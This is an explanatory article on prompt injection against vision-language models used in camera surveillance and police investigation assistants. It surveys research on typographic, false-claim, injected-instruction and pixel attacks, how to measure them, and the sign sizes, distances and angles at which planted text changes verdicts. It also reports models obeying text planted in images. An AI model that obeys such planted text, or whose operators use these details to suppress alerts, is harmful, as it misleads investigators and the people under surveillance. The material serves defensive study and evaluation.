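# Prompt injection through camera frames and retrieved records in AI surveillance and investigation systems

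## How a camera frame or a record becomes a verdict

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to examine as one input, and text in the material can make it follow someone other than the operator. The attack is called "indirect" when the text arrives in material that the operator asked the model to examine. This form matters for surveillance and police investigation, where the material consists of camera frames, number-plate reads, incident reports and the contents of seized phones. Some of the people who write this material have a strong interest in what the model concludes.

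The model in these systems is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. Older video detectors look for a fixed list of things, such as people or cars. With a VLM, an operator can ask a new question in ordinary language, such as whether a frame shows a fight or a blue van, without retraining the model. Software or a person then turns the model's answer into a verdict of alert, no alert, match or irrelevant.

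### From a camera frame to an alert

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of this kind in enough detail to follow every step. The researchers, from the universities of Padua and Örebro and the Rome company CY4GATE, ran the system on 950 videos from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance recordings. The videos cover 13 crime categories and total about 34 hours.

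The software takes one frame from each second of video and discards the rest. At 30 frames a second, the rate in the published sample log, the model receives one frame in thirty. It also processes each frame separately, so nothing in the pipeline connects a raised arm in one frame with a person on the ground in the next.

Each frame then goes to the model with a question about one crime category. The simplest of three phrasings is "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" With the other two, the operator asks whether the frame could be interpreted as showing fighting, and whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it does. The operator writes the question, which stays the same from frame to frame, but the frame captures whatever is in front of the camera, including any writing. Other systems also put a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before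 the question and the frame.

The model answers in a few tokens, or word fragments. A parser sorts the answer into Yes, No or Unclear, with Unclear covering anything that is neither Yes nor No. This fixed format is called an output schema. The design is fail-open because only a Yes can raise an alert, so an answer the parser cannot read has the same effect as a No.

A confidence filter comes next. At every token the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software averages the highest of these probabilities over the whole answer:

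$$\zeta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max_j \sigma(\mathbf{s}_i)_j$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and σ(**s**ᵢ) is the model's probability distribution at token *i*. The software saves a frame as an alert if the answer is Yes and ζ reaches a threshold τ. In their experiments, Cavasin and colleagues set τ for each model at the tenth-highest score among its Yes answers, so the software saves ten frames unless scores tie. The score measures the model's confidence in the words it produced, and they warn against treating it as the probability that a crime occurred.

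The system logs every answer with the frame number, time, question, model and confidence. An officer opens the saved frames, reviews the original footage around them and decides what they mean. A frame whose answer was No is also in the log, but nothing prompts anyone to open it. Even in a saved frame, the officer may not notice the text that the model read.

Other designs add a text stage between the video and the verdict. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) had the VLM describe a clip in words, and a separate language classifier scored how well the description supported labels such as "fighting". The classifier never saw the video, so if the VLM copies words from the scene into its description, or changes the description to suit them, the classifier cannot check the description against the footage.

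### How often the verdict is wrong without an attacker

To check the answers, Cavasin and colleagues labeled by hand all 5,909 frames sampled from 65 videos, five from each category. The crime in question was visible in 2,342 frames and absent from the other 3,567. They tested the three phrasings on four open models, each with about seven billion parameters. The true-positive rate is the share of frames showing the crime for which a model answered Yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of the remaining frames for which it answered Yes. The last column of the table is calculated from these two rates and the frame counts.

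| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of Yes answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.25 | 0.06 | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.78 | 0.55 | 48% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.95 | 0.82 | 43% |

InstructBLIP did little better than a program that answers Yes to everything. Such a program would have been right 40% of the time, because the crime was visible in 40% of the frames, and InstructBLIP was right 43% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL has the opposite weakness and misses the crime in three out of four frames that show it. Ordinary street footage contains far less crime than this test set, so if the error rates stayed the same, a Yes from any of these models would be right much less often there.

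Frame-by-frame scoring is a harsh test of a triage tool, because an officer needs only one good frame to find an incident. Over the full set of crime videos, Qwen2.5-VL gave at least one Yes in 67% of cases before the confidence filter. On 50 videos with no crime, queried for all 13 categories, it gave at least one Yes in only 1.5% of cases, against 62% for InstructBLIP. The paper's headline figure, a saving of more than 85% in review time, compares the model's running time with the length of the video and leaves out the time an officer spends on the alerts.

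The wording of the question alone can change the results. With the middle phrasing, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" on 4,720 of the 5,909 frames, although nobody had planted anything in the footage. Those answers were all recorded as Unclear and raised no alert, and the model's true-positive rate fell to 0.17. The paper mentions adversarial susceptibility among the known risks of VLMs but does not test prompt injection, so its figures serve here only as a baseline.

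Benschop and colleagues, one of whom works at the Dutch National Policelab AI, tested the same Qwen model with their describe-then-classify method. On real-world clips with and without fights, it reached 82% accuracy with 24.5% false positives. They concluded that small models show promise on simple tasks like this one but are not yet reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance. The gap between 6% and 24.5% illustrates that an error rate depends on the whole pipeline and the footage, and that the name of the model predicts little on its own.

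Larger models have trouble with police footage as well. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 185 hours of publicly available body-worn camera recordings from police in Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. A team of 33 students labelled one-second, ten-second and one-minute clips for whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. Of twelve models tested, the best identified what was happening in the one-minute clips about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. Princeton Engineering summarised the work in September 2026 in *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*.

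Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% would not be good enough for a task with these stakes. However, the models the university names, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also did not evaluate the specialised products that police departments buy.

### From a stored record to a case note

An investigation assistant starts from an officer's question, which may come weeks after the camera captured the footage. The assistant is a language model with function access, meaning it can call tools that the system provides. It writes a search that returns retrieved records, which are stored items such as reports, log entries, plate hits or captions. The software places these in the model's input. The model reasons over them, may search again, and produces a list of candidates or a note for the case file, which a person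 then reads.

*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), co-written by people from the Rochester police department in New York, describes such a system for reviewing body-worn camera footage. A model processes each 30-second window of video and sound, and the software stores its structured output in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, an agent (a model that chooses its own next steps) queries the database and retrieves candidate windows. The agent must run the first model on a window again before citing it. This is a sensible guard against a bad stored description, but it does less against hostile text in the scene, because the same model processes the same footage again.

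In this design, a camera frame can become a record. If a camera films words on a wall, the model may include them in its description of the footage, which the system stores in a database. When a later search retrieves that description, it looks like the system's own output.

Reports written with AI go into the same store of records. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* documents that a Texas sheriff's office used Draft One, a report-writing tool from the police supplier Axon, to help write up a case in which it had searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. An assistant that later retrieves such a report reads text that another model helped write.

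### What police use in 2026

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for number-plate readers, is the clearest public example of this technology in use. More than 100,000 plate readers now line American roads, the vast majority of them Flock's, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. The cameras send their footage to a database, where AI catalogues it so that officers can search in plain language for details such as a vehicle's scratches or bumper sticker.

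Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Flock announced a natural-language tool for finding records and images. Police also use free-text search to find people, and 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people with particular hats, vests or skateboards. The search can also run live, as a watch list that monitors video cameras in part of a city until someone who fits a description appears, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which draws on WIRED's reporting.

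Flock is developing a more ambitious product, an investigation tool it first called Nightshift and now calls OS Investigate. WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron revealed it in August 2026 after reconstructing it from files exposed through Flock's own login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. OS Investigate can connect vehicle scans with case files, arrest records, emergency dispatch logs and ballistics data. Its model can use 45 tools, according to WIRED's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*.

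Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* explains that an officer could use the tool to find a possible witness from vehicle movements near a crime, then cross-reference commercial identity records for a name, a home address and relatives. The exposed code contained prompts, search forms and workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so it is unknown how the tool handles hostile text in a record.

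Police already search AI-catalogued footage at scale, but assistants that reason across many kinds of record are only now arriving. VESSI is a laboratory system that is useful here because its steps are published. Nothing in the VESSI paper shows that a police force runs it.

### Who can write to the model, and what they may want

Anyone who can put text in view of a camera can attempt an injection, without needing a login. The text can be on clothing, a vehicle, a shopfront or a screen. The attack can work only if the text is legible at that distance and in that light, and is in view when the software samples a frame. Olga Russakovsky, who led the bodycam research, told Princeton Engineering that real police footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Those conditions reduce the model's accuracy, but they also make an attacker's text harder to read.

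Many people can put text into the records these systems search, even though the records look official. A dispatcher types up what a caller says. Witnesses give statements, residents file reports online, and partner agencies and data brokers supply entries. The owner of a seized phone wrote much of what is on it, possibly expecting it to be searched. An attacker doesn't have to make this text legible to a camera, and it can sit unread for months. The difficulty is getting it retrieved, because it has no effect until a search selects the record that contains it.

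Planted text can be an injected instruction, which tells the model what to do or answer, or a false claim, which states something untrue, such as a wrong date or owner, for the model to accept as fact. In a typographic attack, readable text in a scene makes the model misjudge what the image shows. A defence that looks for commands may catch an injected instruction but miss a false claim, because the claim contains no command and can read like any other line in a file.

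Attackers often want the system to miss an event. In VESSI, any answer except Yes achieves that for a single frame, but hiding a whole incident requires suppressing every frame that would otherwise have made the shortlist. A false alert needs only one frame, and enough confident false alerts could also hide real events by pushing genuine alerts off a shortlist of ten. Other attackers may want to tie a plate or a description to an innocent person, or may only want to delay investigators by making them sort out contradictory records.

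If the assistant can write to a file, send a message or notify a patrol, an attacker may also want to trigger these actions, which may take effect before anyone reads the case note.

How much the attacker knows also matters. Some attackers only suspect that software reads the camera and guess at the rest, while others know the defence and design an attack to get around it, which is called an adaptive attack. That knowledge can be easy to get. Cavasin and colleagues print their question templates and release their code, and anyone can download the four models and practise attacks on them. Reporters recovered prompts from code exposed on Flock's own web pages. Operators would be unwise to assume that their questions will stay secret.

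### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen result occurs. It is simple to compute, but it overstates the attack's effect when the system would often have produced that result anyway. The verdict flip rate corrects for this by including only inputs that the system judged correctly without the planted text. It is the share of those inputs whose verdict changes when the text is added.

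Suppose a tester has 100 frames that each show a fight, and an attacker wants to prevent alerts. The figures below are invented, though the clean alert counts match the true-positive rates of Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP. For simplicity, the example assumes that the planted text never turns a miss into an alert.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on the clean frames | 25 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
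| Alerts with the planted text | 20 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 80 of 100 = 80% | 43 of 100 = 43% |
| Verdict flip rate | 5 of 25 = 20% | 38 of 95 = 40% |

Model A missed 75 of the fights without the text, and adding the text changed only five of its verdicts. The text suppressed 38 alerts that model B would otherwise have raised, yet the attack success rate makes model A seem almost twice as vulnerable. Without the first row, a reader could not tell these situations apart and might well buy the wrong system. Model A is also a poor choice, since an attacker can usually go unnoticed by it without doing anything.

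Covering part of the scene with a sign may itself change a model's answer, so a good test also includes a sign of the same size with harmless text. With only 25 frames answered correctly in the clean run, one more flip changes model A's rate by four percentage points. To measure false alerts, the tester starts with harmless frames that the model correctly did not flag. InstructBLIP has a false-positive rate of 0.82, so it would leave few such frames to test.

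Counting by frame or by incident can change the result as much as the baseline does. Suppose the planted text suppresses each alert with probability 0.9, and an incident would normally produce ten alerts. If the frames were independent, all ten alerts would disappear with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The frames are unlikely to be independent, because the same sign hangs in the same light throughout, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and 90%. A flip rate for single frames isn't enough to determine that figure, so a tester who wants to know whether an incident would go unseen has to run the system on the whole incident.

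## Why a model can obey text it was asked to examine

Planted text changes a verdict through the model's normal operation, so an attacker doesn't need a software bug. The model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's words in much the same form, and its training limits how well it can tell them apart.

### From image patches to one sequence

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM from Google, processes an image. An image encoder divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches produces 256 vectors. A projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and predicts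 the answer one token at a time.

A surveillance system adds a system prompt to this sequence, and an investigation assistant also adds retrieved records. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, write out the calculation for a prompt and an image. With the other two parts included, it becomes:

$$p(y \mid s, q, v, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s, q, v, r, y_{<t})$$

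Here *y* is the answer, *T* is its length in tokens, *s* is the system prompt, *q* is the question, *v* is the image, *r* is the records, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the tokens the model has already produced. All four inputs are on the same side of the bar, and each can raise or lower the probability of the next token. Nothing in the formula marks *s* as instructions to follow or *v* and *r* as only evidence. Many models learn to treat these inputs differently to some degree, but how much depends on their training.

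Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention computes how much each position in the sequence should draw on the others. It applies the same calculation to words and image patches, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it combines the two without distinguishing between them. The model can read lettering in a frame directly from the patch vectors, without first converting it to a string of characters, so a filter that scans only the text inputs misses it.

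Some models add image features at several layers instead of only at the input. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared images containing text with copies from which they had erased it, and looked for the layers where the difference most affected the answer. On photographs of everyday scenes, the effect peaked in the first quarter of the network in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which receive all the image vectors at the input. It peaked about halfway through in Qwen3-VL-4B, which adds image features at several layers. In both designs, what the model reads in the image ends up in the same internal stream as the operator's words.

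### Why a database can keep the two apart

Databases once had a similar problem. If a plate-search form pastes whatever a user types into a database command, the user can type part of a command and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a blank where the plate number goes, and the database treats whatever fills the blank only as a value. If someone submits a command instead of a plate number, the database searches for a plate matching that text and finds none.

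David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models don't separate instructions from data the way databases can. Inside the model, he writes in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

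Developers put tags around each part of the input to show whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool, but the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn to act on them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well four text-only models had learned this. They trained a classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, which tag enclosed a piece of text. Then they put messages written by real users inside tool tags. The classifier still assigned a probability of 76–88% to "user", because the models represented the text according to its style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The study did not include images, so it supports the argument about retrieved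 records more directly than the one about camera frames.

It may be possible to build some separation between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found that none of nine language models had a dedicated mechanism for this. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an experimental mechanism that rotates the vectors of data tokens, so the model receives the same word in a different form when it is data. An attacker can't fake the rotation by changing the wording, which makes it a stronger signal than a tag. The model must still learn what the rotation means, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query.

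### Four effects that can produce the same wrong verdict

Suppose a system should raise an alert for a frame and doesn't. At least four different effects could be responsible.

**A label biases recognition.** *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) traces this effect to early attacks on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Stickers bearing unrelated words made CLIP misjudge the objects they covered. CLIP doesn't carry out instructions, so obedience can't explain the result. The attacker needs to know which object matters to the system and that the model is sensitive to writing. A tester can detect the effect by printing a single noun, which makes no claim and gives no instruction, then swapping it for another noun of the same size. If the reported object changes with the noun, the label is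 biasing recognition.

**The model accepts a false claim.** The model may recognise everything in the scene and still reach the wrong conclusion because the text supplies an innocent explanation. The attacker has to know more about the case, including which facts would make the event look harmless. The sign of this failure is a correct description followed by a wrong conclusion. The conclusion should become correct when the tester removes the claim or adds a reliable record that contradicts it. This evidence is imperfect because the planted text can also influence the description.

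False claims and orders are hard to separate in practice. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) added text to pictures that a GPT-4o agent had been asked to edit. A copyright notice diverted the agent's plan from the user's request in 69% of cases, while three kinds of misleading order did so in 1–21%. A bare order not to edit the picture worked in 42% of cases, so how harmless the request was probably mattered, as well as whether it was worded as a statement or an order.

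**The model follows an injected instruction.** To control the verdict, the attacker needs to guess which answers the system accepts. The clearest test for this behavior is to plant an instruction unrelated to both the scene and the operator's question, because a biased label or false claim would not produce the requested output. Zhu (2025) ran this test with a picture of a tiger in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*. All the models tested could read the planted text, but only the largest open model and the commercial models followed it.

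Zhu's main experiment is harder to interpret. It gave LLaVA-NeXT-72B 500 photographs of cats and dogs, each with four breeds to choose from and faint text instructing the model to name a particular wrong one. The instruction included the breed's name, so a wrong answer could come from obedience or from label bias. Repeating the test with only the breed name would have helped to separate the two.

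**An attacker can change the model's answer by altering pixels, without adding any readable text.** The attacker computes a pattern of small changes that pushes the model towards a chosen output, which usually requires a copy of the model and a good idea of the operator's prompt. A tester would find no text in the image, and random noise of the same strength would have little effect. The attack would also tend to fail on a different model, whereas a legible sign can work on many.

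### Pixel attacks depend on access to the model

NVIDIA demonstrated a pixel attack on PaliGemma 2 using a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. A program with full access to the model adjusted the pixels in small steps, each time making "go" more probable relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" was still nearly four times as probable as "go", but after twenty, "go" was about 3,400 times as probable as "stop", by NVIDIA's published scores. A margin that large could well get the wrong answer past a filter that keeps only confident answers.

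Wang and colleagues used a related method to make four open models output exact sentences chosen in advance, and succeeded about 90% of the time. One of the four was DeepSeek-VL, which Cavasin and colleagues also tried on surveillance video.

The attack succeeds much less often when the attacker has to guess the model. Chang and colleagues computed pixel changes on Qwen2.5-VL, and the best version misled that model as intended in 94% of cases. When they showed the altered pictures to other models, the rate fell to 3–14% on InternVL3 and to at most 1.3% on GPT-4o. Random noise had the intended effect on Qwen2.5-VL in 2.7% of cases.

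Readable text worked better than pixel patterns in Zhu's pet test, where no pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Faint text produced the chosen wrong breed in 37.6% of cases, compared with 4–8% for pixel patterns computed on a smaller model or on the image encoder. The results would probably differ if the attacker had full access to the large model, which Zhu avoided because of the computation required.

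Pixel attacks are even harder to carry out through a camera. NVIDIA found that simple printed patches need almost perfect alignment and are sensitive to lighting and camera noise, although an attacker can train a patch to tolerate some variation. An image file on a seized phone avoids these problems, as long as the system doesn't resize or compress it in a way that destroys the pattern.

### What the 2024 study of GPT-4V measured

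In an early study, Kimura and colleagues measured how often VLMs switch from their assigned task to one written in the image. They used 500 images that each came with several questions. For each image, they gave the model one question as its real task and wrote another in a white margin above the image, with an instruction to answer only that one. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered only the planted question and got it right.

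Instructions placed in an image hijacked GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, in 15.8% of attempts. The rate was 6.6% for Gemini and below 2% for InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. A system prompt telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image cut its rate to 1.8%. The models date from 2023, so these figures are out of date, but the study's explanation is still useful. The attack could succeed only if the model could read about 134 characters and follow the instruction they contained. Across the five models, the attack's success rose with accuracy on a separate reading test, with a correlation of 0.861.

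Five models is a small sample, and the scoring contributes to the correlation because an attack counts as successful only if the model answers the planted question correctly. InstructBLIP switched to the planted question in 4.4% of cases but answered it correctly in only 41% of those, so its success rate was 1.8%. A surveillance attacker may not need a correct answer, since a confused reply is enough in a fail-open system. This study would have counted that reply as a failed attack.

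### Font size, blur and embedding distance

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large planted text has to be before a model acts on it. The researchers added instructions to ordinary photographs and gave them to GPT-4-turbo at five text sizes, with 800 attempts at each. The success rate rose from zero at the smallest size to 38% at the largest. The model received no question alongside the image, so no other instruction competed with the planted text.

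*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), published in April by a Cisco team, reports the more detailed test. The team rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images 1,024 pixels square, using twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They then rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded the 20-pixel version. The table shows how often each model complied, and its last column gives the result when the same requests arrived as ordinary text.

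| Model | 6 px | Best size | 20 px, clean | 20 px, rotated 30° | 20 px, heavy blur | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 2.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 37.7% | 26.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 43.4% | 24.9% | 25.2% | 48.9% |

Most of the gain came as the text grew from 6 to 10 pixels, and larger text made little further difference. Rotation roughly halved the rate for three of the four models, including Claude, which the paper describes as relatively stable. Small differences deserve little weight, because Qwen3-VL's best result, 48.2% at 20 pixels on a clean image, fell to 43.4% in a second run under the same conditions.

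Balakrishnan and colleagues told the models to follow the text in the image, switched off the hosting service's guardrails for the three commercial models, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often text in an image reverses a model's verdict. A surveillance operator wants the model to treat the text as evidence, so the study is more useful for learning when models can read text, and when they refuse to follow it, than for estimating how often a sign would suppress an alert.

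The team also looked for a way to predict success without running the attack. They used two embedding models, which place images and texts in a shared space of vectors, and measured the distance between each rendered request and its original wording:

$$d = \left\lVert \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{image}} \rVert} - \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{text}}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_{\text{text}} \rVert} \right\rVert_2$$

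A small distance *d* means the embedding model represents the picture of the words much like the words themselves. Across the twelve font sizes, attacks succeeded more often when *d* was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Across the visual conditions, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. The weakest, −0.63 for GPT-4o, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

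Embedding distance seems to measure mainly legibility. With one of the embedding models, it kept falling as the text grew from 10 to 28 pixels, but the attack success rate barely changed. Distance was also a poor guide to which kinds of request would succeed. When requests were shown to GPT-4o as images, the group with the smallest average distance never succeeded, while a group with a larger distance succeeded 38% of the time. An operator could use distance to estimate whether a model can read a sign, but would still have to test whether the model obeys it.

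### Are better models safer?

Better models read more of what is in front of the camera, including an attacker's text, but they have often also had more training to resist it. An attack's chance of success is the chance that the model reads the text multiplied by the chance that it obeys text it has read. To use invented numbers, if a model reads 50% of planted signs and obeys 20% of those it reads, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If a new version reads 95% of signs and still obeys 20% of those, the success rate rises to 19%. If training also cuts obedience to 5%, the success rate falls to just under 5%.

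The 2024 results and Zhu's tiger test fit the first half of this explanation, since the more capable models were the ones that obeyed. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model obeys. In Cisco's experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, complied with text in images about six times as often as GPT-4o. Differences in refusal training are a likely reason, although the experiment didn't isolate them.

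Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and acting in seven models. GPT-5 read the added text well, but in runs without added defences, misleading text changed none of its plans and helpful text changed only 3.7%. Misleading text changed 8% of GPT-4o's plans, and helpful text changed 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded slightly more often to misleading text (11.5%) than to helpful text (9.3%). GPT-5 looks safest against misleading text, but it also ignored almost all the helpful text. A surveillance model can't disregard writing, because number plates, shop names and uniforms are part of the evidence.

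A low success rate for familiar attacks may also overstate a model's resistance. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary commands in web pages, all but one of the language models they tested as agents obeyed at most 2% of the time. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on every model. The researchers conclude that training had taught the models to recognise common attacks but not to track where text came from. The newest VLMs in all these studies date from 2025, so a buyer considering a later one needs new results, including some from attacks designed for that model.

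## Text placed in front of a camera

A sign in a street reaches the model only after a lens, a sensor, a video encoder and often a resizing step have each removed some detail. To change a verdict, the sign's text must appear in a frame that the software samples and stay legible through all of these steps. The model must then give the text more weight than the rest of the scene. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured parts of this process, mostly with robots, drones and driving software. None tested planted text on footage from a fixed surveillance camera, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to such cameras.

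### How large the letters are when they reach the model

The further away a letter is, the smaller it appears in the image. If the text faces the lens, the height of a letter in the recorded frame is:

$$h_{\text{px}} = f_{\text{px}} \times \frac{H}{D}$$

Here *H* is the real height of the letter and *D* is its distance from the camera, both in metres. The focal length in pixels, *f*, depends on the lens and the resolution. For a frame 1,920 pixels wide with a 90° horizontal field of view, *f* is 960 pixels.

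With this camera, a letter 10 cm high and 10 m away is 960 × 0.10 / 10 = 9.6 pixels high. If the software shrinks the frame to 672 pixels wide before passing it to the model, the letter shrinks to about 3.4 pixels. Most of the gain in Cisco's font-size test came between 6 and 10 pixels, so resizing could make this borderline text unreadable. Letters filmed in a street probably need more pixels than the clean text in that test.

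Some VLMs divide a large image into tiles instead of shrinking the whole frame, which keeps the detail. Other systems detect a person or vehicle first and send the model only that part of the picture. A crop from the original frame would keep the letters at 9.6 pixels, and the text would fill much more of the image. An operator assessing a camera therefore has to measure the letters in the image the model receives, which may differ a lot from the one on the monitor.

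The formula gives a best case, because it leaves out angle, movement and compression. Turning a sign 60° to the side halves the width of its letters in the image. Movement smears them by *f* × speed × exposure time / distance. If someone walks across the view at 1.5 m/s, 10 m from the camera, an exposure of 1/50 of a second smears the text by 2.9 pixels, almost a third of the letter height in the example. Longer exposures, which are common at night, increase the smear. Video compression then removes fine detail, including parts of small letters.

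If the software samples one frame per second, text that is legible for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of being captured legibly. One legible frame may be enough to cause a false alert, but hiding a 30-second fight could require legible text in about 30 frames.

### How distance, angle and blur affected a printed instruction

The most detailed measurements come from Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They put instructions on ordinary objects, such as paper bags and posters, without tailoring them to the operator's question. They first tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor scenes. More than 100 queries asked the models to answer questions about the scene, plan tasks or choose directions. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the word specified in the instruction.

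The headline success rate of 98% is the highest individual result. The average over all ten models, both simulators and all three kinds of task is about 80%, and the lowest result is 16%. The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%. GPT-4o mini followed the sign in only 20% of questions about street scenes, but in more than 90% of planning and navigation tasks in the same streets.

The signs addressed the model by a name that the researchers had given it in its prompt. An attacker might not have this advantage against a surveillance model, which may have no name or one that outsiders don't know. In a preliminary test on four commercial models, all four obeyed the sign when it used the right name and carried out their original task when it used the wrong one. The results tables have no figures for scenes without a sign, so they may include answers that would have contained the chosen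 word anyway.

For the physical tests, Ling and colleagues mounted a camera on a small driverless vehicle and had six of the models navigate. Overall success ranged from 80% to 98% across models. They then varied the conditions. The averages below are simple means of the published results for the six models.

| Condition | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 81–99% |
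| 3 m away | 77% | 50–89% |
| 4 m away | 60% | 36–71% |
| 5 m away | 23% | 5–36% |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 67–99% |
| Viewed from 45° | 71% | 53–82% |
| Viewed from 60° | 15% | 3–31% |
| Heavy blur | 41% | 25–55% |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% |

Darkness had little effect on the attack, but distance and angle had a large effect. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is hard to reconcile with an average success rate of 15% at 60°. The success rate also depended on the surface, averaging 92% on a paper bag and 69% on a wall poster. The poster is closer to what a fixed camera would see.

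Poor legibility doesn't explain all the failures. Ten volunteers still gave the text full marks for legibility when the researchers rotated it by 45° in simulation, but the attack's average success rate across the models fell from 94% to 48%. Language also had a large effect. English signs succeeded 94% of the time on average, compared with 52% for French, 49% for Spanish and 43% for Chinese. GPT-4o was an exception and followed signs in each of the four languages at least 87% of the time.

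The results on size are the most useful for judging the risk to a surveillance camera. In the simulated streets, average success was 90% when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, but fell to 55% at 9%, 32% at 5%, and 2% at 3%. At 10 m, the 1,920 × 1,080 camera from the earlier example covers an area 20 m wide and just over 11 m high, so an object would need a surface of about 11 square metres to fill 5% of the image. An A3 sheet would fill about 0.06% at that distance, and would have to be roughly one metre from the camera to fill 5%. Most of the successful tests were equivalent to seeing a sign at close range, although a model that receives a sharper image could read a smaller one.

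### When text outweighs the rest of the scene

The simplest test of whether text can override the rest of a picture uses a single word. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues assembled 1,162 photographs of everyday objects with misleading words on sticky notes. Nine people handwrote the notes and took the photographs with different smartphones. Each scene also has a clean version and one with digitally added text, so the researchers could separate the effect of the word from the difficulty of the photograph.

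Westerhoff and colleagues report that the words on the notes reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and by up to 50 points in smaller LLaVA models. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), which summarizes the study, gives a range of 2.67 to 66.37 points across 99 models. The notes gave no instructions, so the effect is label bias rather than obedience. Digital text had much the same effect as handwriting, which lends some support to studies that paste text into images, although the comparison covers only phone photographs.

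*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions with higher stakes, including a task close to surveillance in which police send a drone to find a particular patrol car. The drone's software, CloudTrack, uses a detector to pick out cars and then uses a VLM to check whether each one matches the description. The researchers digitally added false police markings to civilian cars in simulated aerial images. An attack succeeded if the VLM identified the wrong car as the police car.

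The other two tasks involved safety decisions. In one, a drone had to land on an empty roof and avoid a crowded one. In the other, a driving system called DriveLM chose a car's next action from real street photographs, some of which showed people crossing. The table gives the results on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | Model | Attacker's answer without the text | Attacker's answer with the text |
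|---|---|---|---|
| Find a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Find a police car | InternVL2.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Choose a landing site | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Choose a landing site | InternVL2.5 | 22% | 52% |
| Drive | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
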